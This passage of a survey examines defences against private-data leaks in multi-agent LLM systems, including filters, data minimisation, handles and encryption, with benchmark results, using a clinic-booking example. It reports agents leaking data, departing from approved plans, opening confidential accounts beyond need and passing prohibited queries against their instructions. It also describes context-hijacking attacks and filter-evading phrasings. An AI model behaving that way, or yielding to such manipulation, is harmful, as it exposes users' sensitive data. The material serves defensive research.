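PrivacyFlow, which Staab and colleagues published in October 2026, checks data flows before the first action. A planner lists the data that each recipient would get, with its origin and original purpose. A second agent works out what each recipient could infer by combining this data with what they already know. A third agent compares each flow with the norms of the setting the data came from, and a judge approves the plan, blocks it, asks the user or sends it back for revision. The agent that carries out the plan receives a list of the data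 it may send.

The table compares ordinary agents with PrivacyFlow on 986 sequences of about six tasks each. Utility is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent did what the user wanted.

| Model | Tasks without a privacy failure | Whole sequences without one | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.2% → 96.6% | 51.6% → 81.7% | 0.85 → 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.5% → 95.0% | 52.9% → 75.1% | 0.97 → 0.94 |
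| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% → 93.4% | 37.8% → 68.8% | 0.96 → 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% → 95.1% | 38.3% → 75.3% | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Kimi K2 | 68.1% → 90.7% | 13.0% → 58.8% | 0.89 → 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.5% → 94.0% | 14.6% → 69.8% | 0.90 → 0.72 |

These are large improvements, but between 18% and 41% of sequences still had at least one failure. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow also took almost four times as long. Most of the new task failures the researchers examined for that model were incomplete actions, such as an email missing a necessary detail, rather than refusals.

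Asking the user for approval can recover some of the lost usefulness, but it also gives the user more work. GPT-5.4 asked for approval in 89.4% of tasks. The "user" was another model that accepted most proposals, so the tests don't show how a busy patient would respond to that many questions.

Early mistakes mattered here too, as 90% of the 200 failures analysed with Gemini 3.8 Flash began in the initial assessment of sensitivity or in the planner's list. Later checks could only work with the data on that list. In one case, the agent wrote "medical hardship" to a hospital that was owed money. Despite the vague wording, the hospital could look up the details in its own records. PrivacyFlow also has no software that enforces the approved list, so the agent carrying out the plan can still depart from it.

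### Filters outside the model

A filter in the orchestration framework can remove data even if the sending model ignores its instructions, but only on the channels the filter covers. In *AgentLeak*'s tests, filtering final outputs cut the leak rate in those outputs from 48% to 1% but left internal leakage at 31%.

The researchers then built a prototype that filtered both messages between agents and writes to shared memory. In 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In most of the lost tasks, agents had a legitimate need to share private data. The prototype had the advantage of a list, supplied by the benchmark, of every private field and which ones each task required. A clinic would rarely have such a list for every booking.

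The filter in Wu and colleagues' look-ahead system also has a list of items to remove, and it blocks a message if it can't remove one safely. Their threat model excludes information that a compromised agent hides in code within a permitted message.

Without a list of the personal data to remove, a filter has to recognise it from the text alone. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) tested filters on 900 personal details in 100 documents. Fixed text patterns, combined with the known name of the person each document was about, caught 800. The 100 they missed were all names of people given as references, which look like any other names. Three designs that added a language-recognition model caught all 900 in this small test.

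*REDACT* (2026), a benchmark with 51 types of personal data in 25 languages, was much harder. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 means finding all the personal data without flagging anything else. Rule-based detection was weakest on highly sensitive data and on facts that the text didn't state word for word, and a patient's diagnosis can easily be both.

### Deciding by recipient

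Blanket redaction removes private values regardless of the recipient. This doesn't suit the booking, since the insurance-checking agent needs the diagnosis and the eligibility service doesn't. Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter, RECONS, detects a private value, determines whether the recipient may have it, and transforms it if not. It encrypts identifiers into others of the same format and replaces names with consistent pseudonyms. For facts such as diagnoses, it rewrites the sentence, or deletes the fact if the rewriting fails.

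They tested it on 405 scenarios that they hadn't used in development, each in six arrangements of agents.

| Protection | Unauthorised disclosures remaining | Authorised disclosures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | – |
| Presidio, an open-source redaction tool | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

(The paper gives 0% for the empty cell, which doesn't fit its own definition, because a system with no filter removes nothing.)

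RECONS left about as much unauthorised disclosure as blanket redaction but preserved far more of the authorised disclosures, although only 10 of the 405 scenarios contained any authorised disclosures of this kind. A simpler version, which used a list of permitted fields and ignored the recipient, preserved 100% of the authorised disclosures and left 29.81% of the unauthorised ones. Most of the advantage over blanket redaction therefore seems to come from having a list of permissions, and much less from checking the recipient.

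The main weakness was detection. The detector had missed 95.5% of the 10,116 unauthorised disclosures that remained, so RECONS made no decision about them. RECONS left 17.6% of names, addresses and similar values exposed, but 55.7% of facts that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as diagnoses and legal strategies.

Tool arguments were the worst channel, with 43.9% remaining. In development tests, the detector found 85.3% of identifiers and similar values in messages between agents but only 39.2% of those in tool arguments. RECONS also can't identify the final recipient of a tool call, so it uses the list of permitted fields instead. The query to the eligibility service leaves the clinic as a tool call, so it is one of the hardest hops to filter.

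Ogundoyin and Ikram also tried a rule that altered a value whenever its recipient had some path to an unauthorised agent. The rule would have altered 14 of 17 authorised values in a development sample, so they left it out. RECONS therefore checks only the next recipient and depends on detecting the value again at each later hop.

### The arithmetic of repeated filters

Suppose a filter misses a private value 10% of the time. If the value must pass three filters and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is:

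> 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the filters share the same blind spot, whatever passes the first also passes the other two, and the chance is still 10%.

With one filter at each hop of the booking, the first recipient is the most likely to see the antidepressant note. If each filter misses the note 10% of the time, mistakes are independent, and agents forward everything they receive, the note reaches the scheduling agent 10% of the time, the insurance-checking agent 1% and the eligibility service 0.1%. A filter at the third hop doesn't protect the patient if the scheduling agent was the one that shouldn't have seen the note.

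Filters add up differently when one agent writes to several others. If five recipients each have a separate filter, the chance that at least one receives the value is:

> 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%

A shared blind spot lowers this chance to 10%, but then all five receive the value together.

| Outcome | Independent mistakes | Same blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Value passes three filters in a row | 0.1% | 10% |
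| At least one of five recipients gets it | 41% | 10% |
| All five recipients get it | 0.001% | 10% |

Real filters probably fall between these extremes. Let *s* be the share of private values that none of the filters can detect, and *q* the chance that a filter independently misses one of the others. After *n* filters, the share that gets through is:

> s + (1 − s) × qⁿ

If *s* is 5% and each filter misses 10% overall, *q* is about 5.3%. Three filters then let through 5.01%, and a hundred would still let through 5%.

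Adding filters also increases false alarms. If each filter wrongly removes the patient's insurer number 2% of the time, three independent filters will remove it in nearly 6% of bookings, causing the eligibility check to fail.

### How often checks fail together

Using different models might seem to make the mistakes independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, which had to judge how one sentence relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli calculated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth from the average correlation between the models' errors, 0.391:

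> 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Sorting sentences is a different task from finding private data, and people often disagree about the right answers in the dataset Kohli used. But if two privacy filters that each miss 10% had the same correlation, both would miss a value this often:

> 0.1² + 0.391 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.045, or 4.5%

That is more than four times the 1% that independence would give.

Switching to a model from another provider may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. The papers disagree about how much the developer matters, but neither supports multiplying miss rates as if the models were independent.

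Repeating the same check helps even less. When RECONS had a model rewrite 35 sensitive facts, 27 passed its detector on the first attempt, and the other eight failed all three. In *Redacting Personal Data*, the pattern filter missed 100 names and would have missed the same ones on a second run.

A different kind of filter, based on rules, can fix gaps the developer knows about. Ogundoyin and Ikram noticed that their detector found only 19.6% of local phone numbers, added a rule for that format, and raised the figure to 99.3%. This approach can't fix gaps that developers haven't noticed, and facts such as diagnoses have no fixed format for a rule to match.

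A filter's miss rate measures past performance and can't serve as a guarantee, which would have to cover every message an agent might write, including wordings that nobody has tested. The rate depends on what agents write. RECONS would miss more than 29.25% in a clinic whose messages were mostly about diagnoses, since it did worst on facts of that kind. Even a filter that caught all 300 values in a random test could, at 95% confidence, miss about 1% of similar ones. Attackers can also choose their wording deliberately. One who finds a phrase that the filter misses can use it every time, and further copies of that filter will miss it too.

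## Withholding the data at the source

If the patient's assistant never sends the antidepressant note, later agents can't repeat it, however careless they are or however persuasive an attacker is. A filter, by contrast, has to recognise private data every time an agent writes a message. Withholding also works over any number of hops. If the assistant's messages are statistically independent of a secret and nobody else supplies it, the data-processing inequality implies that no later message contains any information about it.

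Both conditions can fail, since "afternoons only" is related to the note and the clinic may already have the patient's prescriptions from a hospital. An assistant can still withhold a lot by sending only what the task needs, replacing a value with a reference, or having another party compute an answer on encrypted data.

### Selecting fields before the conversation starts

*Air Gap* (Bagdasaryan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) starts from an attack called context hijacking, in which an outside party asks an assistant for private data and adds a story that would make sharing it reasonable. In the paper's example, a restaurant taking a booking claims that aliens are attacking and that it needs the user's data to save Earth.

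The AirGapAgent defence uses two models. The first, a minimiser, receives the user's task and full profile, but never the outside party's messages, and selects the fields the task needs. The second talks to the outside party and receives only those fields. The outside party may still fool the second model with a made-up story, but that model can't reveal a field it never received. If the outside party has a good reason to want more, the assistant can ask the user.

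The researchers tested this on synthetic profiles and tasks such as making a restaurant reservation or preparing for a doctor's appointment. The table shows how often each agent protected information it shouldn't share.

| Model | Ordinary agent, plain question | Ordinary agent, attack | AirGapAgent, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 92.0% |
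| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 90.9% |

With plain questions, AirGapAgent also shared less of the information it should have, by 0.7 to 10.2 percentage points depending on the model. Gemini Ultra labeled which information was appropriate to share, so its own score is probably inflated.

The minimiser can be wrong about what a task needs. On a harder set of tasks, it withheld 90% of private fields on average. When these fields were private, it always withheld medications, but withheld age only 50% of the time and exercise hours 40%. A field it shares can also reveal one it withholds, such as an email address that contains the user's name. When the minimiser was given only the general area of the task, such as "healthcare", the share of private fields it withheld fell from 89.6% to 56.9%. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) still lists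 working out what data a natural-language request requires as an open problem.

For the physiotherapy booking, a good minimiser would select every field except the private note. But AirGapAgent selects whole fields. If the calendar shows her mornings as free and only the note explains why she can't use them, the minimiser must either include the whole note or let the clinic offer times that won't work.

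### Sending the conclusion without the reason

*MNC* solves this by letting an agent send something derived from private data. A developer defines the possible disclosures in advance, such as a full explanation, a redacted summary or one feasible time. The software discards any that wouldn't let the recipient do its job, then sends the remaining one with the lowest estimated risk. It also attaches terms specifying the recipient, the purpose, an expiry time, and whether anyone may forward, log or store the message.

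*MNC* tested its method on 600 coordination tasks with three small models. When agents shared freely, reading their internal traffic raised the best attacker's accuracy by 32.6 percentage points over reading the public output alone. With the method, the gain was 3.5 points. It was also 3.5 points when agents sent only a short receipt without enforcing any terms, so the terms apparently added little to this part of the protection. They did limit how the message could be used afterwards. In a separate test with identical text, forbidden uses such as forwarding or storage succeeded 99.9% of the time without enforcement and 0.4% with it. As with labels, that control ends when the message reaches a system that doesn't enforce it.

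For some tasks, no disclosure is safe. In 400 cases designed to include such tasks, free sharing completed 86.5% but exposed forbidden information in 58.4%. The basic version of *MNC* completed 68.4% and exposed forbidden information in 4.2%. A version that could pass difficult cases to a trusted broker completed 80.4% and exposed it in 1.6%. The broker handled 41.6% of the cases and must see the private data to handle them.

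*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) limits the private data in tool calls by rewriting their arguments. If a user asks about the weather near her oncologist, an assistant may send the weather service the name and address of a cancer hospital, when "New York" would be enough. Across 20 everyday requests, three models included unneeded private data in 81–88% of tool calls, and still did so in 36–76% when instructed to minimise it. ToolMinimize compares each call with the tool's description, then deletes, generalises, replaces or shortens argument values.

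In 15 delegation scenarios, withholding data at the source cut a score for unnecessary private data from 12.60 to zero. But the score counts only data that the software detects in fields it considers unnecessary. Its basic detector found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers, so a message that scores zero can still contain private data.

The same principle applies to what an agent reads. *Minim* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each element on a user's screen for sensitivity and necessity, and removes what the task doesn't need before a remote model sees the screen. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents limit their own reading. Five models could find a missing fact by asking the user, checking a public page or opening a confidential account. All three sources gave the same answer, but the account also exposed unrelated personal data.

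The agents opened the account in 30% of valid runs, and in 45% when the user was unavailable. The increase is a concern for long chains, where later agents often can't reach the patient. A privacy instruction lowered the 30% rate by only about one percentage point, and labels showing how intrusive each source was lowered it by about seven points. The instruction and labels together roughly halved it.

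No selector can verify that it has found the smallest sufficient disclosure. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) searches for the least revealing version of a prompt that still gets a useful response, but the result depends on which model answers. The patient's assistant has no information about which models the clinic and its suppliers use.

### Handles that only one service can redeem

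An agent can sometimes pass on a value without reading it by forwarding a handle, which stands in for the value like the hidden variables in FIDES. A trusted service then exchanges the handle for the real value. In the booking, the assistant could give the clinic a handle for the patient's insurer number. The clinic's agents would forward it, and the eligibility service would redeem it after proving its identity to a vault that holds the number.

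If an agent sends the handle to the wrong company, that company can't use it, even after ten more hops. This works only if the vault checks who is asking, because if anyone holding the handle can redeem it, forwarding the handle is as bad as forwarding the number. The eligibility service sees the number once it redeems the handle, and could then pass the number on.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tests a vault that stores passwords and similar credentials. The agent names the service to call, and the vault supplies the credential. In the tests, calls succeeded without the agent holding a reusable credential, and unrelated sites received no credentials.

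Handles need to keep enough detail for the agent to work. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) hides file names, email addresses and passwords from the company that runs the model. Software on the user's computer replaces each private value with a handle and restores the value when a local tool needs it. For example, a PDF whose name mentions laying off Bob appears to the model as a numbered sensitive document, identified as a PDF in the legal folder.

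On 200 tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 98.0% of the time with these stand-ins, 100% with the real values and 2.5% with generic redaction. Three other models scored 89.5–100% with SlotGuard. An observer can also use the details that help the model to tell that the user has a sensitive legal document. Xia and Park acknowledge that format and context can reveal information, and that their software may fail to detect some private values.

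A handle can also hide a patient's identity while leaving her medical details readable. In *Distributed Agent Reasoning Across Independent Systems With Strict Data Locality*, Vaughan and Vaughan (2025) built a chain much like the booking, with agents for a clinic, an insurer and a network of specialists. The clinic replaces the patient's identity with a token computed from her patient number and a secret key. The insurer uses the token to find her policy, then omits it when asking the specialist agent whether the treatment is appropriate.

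The specialist agent therefore gets no identifier, but it gets her symptoms and previous treatment. The insurer's table also lists an insurance number beside each token, and a real insurer could match that number to a name. Since the token never changes, the insurer can link all of her requests. Vaughan and Vaughan present the system as a proof of concept and did no security testing.

The example also shows how vague wording can cause problems. The clinic asks about "conservative management" for knee pain, and the insurer answers that the plan doesn't cover it. Yet the insurer's rules list physiotherapy, a standard part of such treatment, as covered under every plan. The insurer may have refused because its rules have no entry for "conservative management".

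Handles don't work for facts that an agent must reason about. The scheduling agent needs to read the diagnosis to choose a suitable physiotherapist, so a handle in place of "slipped disc" wouldn't help it.

### Computing an answer on encrypted data

The insurance check needs only a yes-or-no answer. Encryption can let agents pass along the diagnosis without reading it and, in some systems, let a service compute the answer without reading the diagnosis. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, December 2025, last revised May 2026) combines these methods in a three-level framework.

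| Level | What happens to the data | What the recipient can read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent sends it unencrypted | Everything |
| 2 | Software encrypts each value before the agent receives it | Values that the recipient's key can open |
| 3 | The agent computes a result, and software encrypts it | The result, normally only if the recipient may see every input |

Level 2 protects data from intermediaries. In one example, a credit score passes through three agents, and only the agent that requested it can decrypt it. Level 2 also protects against mistakes. If an agent confuses Aron with Aaron and retrieves the wrong salary, Aron's manager receives a value that she can't open.

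At Level 3, the computing agent normally reads the inputs unencrypted. Hiding them from that agent requires fully homomorphic encryption, an optional method that computes on encrypted values and produces an encrypted result.

Karthikeyan and colleagues define security by comparing two situations. In the real one, the attacker controls the model's random choices, and so effectively everything it writes, but can't control the trusted software around it. In the ideal one, a simulator replaces the agent and can obtain only the database entries the attacker is allowed to see. The system is secure if the attacker can't tell the two situations apart. The guarantee therefore holds even if the model misbehaves, but it depends on the software, the keys and the access rule attached to each value.

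With homomorphic encryption, the booking could work like this:

1. The patient's assistant encrypts a code for her diagnosis with a key that only it can reverse.
2. The clinic's agents forward the encrypted code to the eligibility service.
3. The service compares the code with the list of covered conditions without decrypting it, and returns an encrypted yes or no.
4. The assistant decrypts the answer and tells the clinic whether the policy covers the treatment.

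The insurance-checking agent and the eligibility service never receive the diagnosis, but the scheduling agent still does because it needs it for a different job.

This method can be slow. In the AgentCrypt tests, sorting 50 encrypted numbers took around 150 seconds on a cloud machine with four virtual processors. Checking one diagnosis against a short list requires far fewer comparisons, but the tests didn't include that task. The eligibility service would also have to support the method.

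The AgentCrypt paper reports that its system preserved privacy in all 914 test scenarios and that agents gave correct results in about 84% of them. The total appears to count one set of 144 scenarios four times, once for each type of accidental error. Across the other 338, which cover attacks and more complicated workflows, average correctness was about 63%. Correctness was 48.2% when a four-hop chain could send data to the wrong agent. An agent that can't read a value can still send it to the wrong place, so the patient's booking may fail even if her data stays private.

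Encrypting data across several hops protects it only from agents that don't have the key. In one test, a compliance agent in the middle of the chain saw all the data because it decrypted it, checked it and encrypted it again. The agent's instructions prohibited questions that would identify the person with the highest or lowest value in a dataset, but it let them through. The software's access rules still prevented a disclosure.

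Those rules also have to be correct. When the researchers removed the rules from some values and sent 120 queries for them, AgentCrypt stopped every time without returning data. But if a rule is wrong, AgentCrypt still enforces it. Someone would have to notice that the patient's calendar note is private before AgentCrypt could protect it.

### What the answer gives away

Hiding the inputs doesn't hide what the answer implies about them, however strong the encryption of the computation. Suppose the clinic's system recognises 64 diagnoses and a policy covers physiotherapy for eight of them. Anyone who reads "covered" can rule out the other 56. If a second answer confirms that the policy allows twelve sessions, and only two of the eight diagnoses qualify for that many, two possibilities remain.

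Karthikeyan and colleagues acknowledge that decrypting a result reveals its value, and suggest differential privacy where this matters. The noise this adds would make an insurance decision unreliable, so it is better to give the answer only to agents that need it and to limit how many related questions they can ask.

### When the task reveals the secret

Sometimes an agent can't do a task without revealing the private fact. Li and Xu found that no prompt they tried stopped models from oversharing when users searched for addiction support, looked up a clinic for sexually transmitted infections or asked for directions from home to rehab. Rewriting the request has limits too. In 20 tests with simulated services, ToolMinimize's changes produced equivalent results in 16. The other four were map requests that failed because it had removed a required address.

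To book the appointment, the clinic has to know that the patient wants physiotherapy. The eligibility service may not need her diagnosis, but it can see which clinic is asking. The name of a general physiotherapy clinic adds little to what the request already reveals, but the name of an addiction service could reveal the reason for treatment even if every medical field is empty.

The clinic could ask for a list of everything the policy covers and look up the treatment itself. The service wouldn't learn which treatment she wants, but the clinic would learn more about her policy, and the service would still know which clinic had asked. An intermediary that handles checks for many kinds of clinic could hide the clinic's name from the service, but the intermediary would then know it.

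*MNC* warns that a pattern of free times may also reveal the reason behind it, even after an agent removes words such as "medical". Offering the clinic three afternoon times reveals less than sending her whole calendar. But if the clinic keeps proposing mornings and the assistant keeps refusing, the clinic will learn that she avoids them, just as Rani's insurer could learn a price limit from a series of offers.
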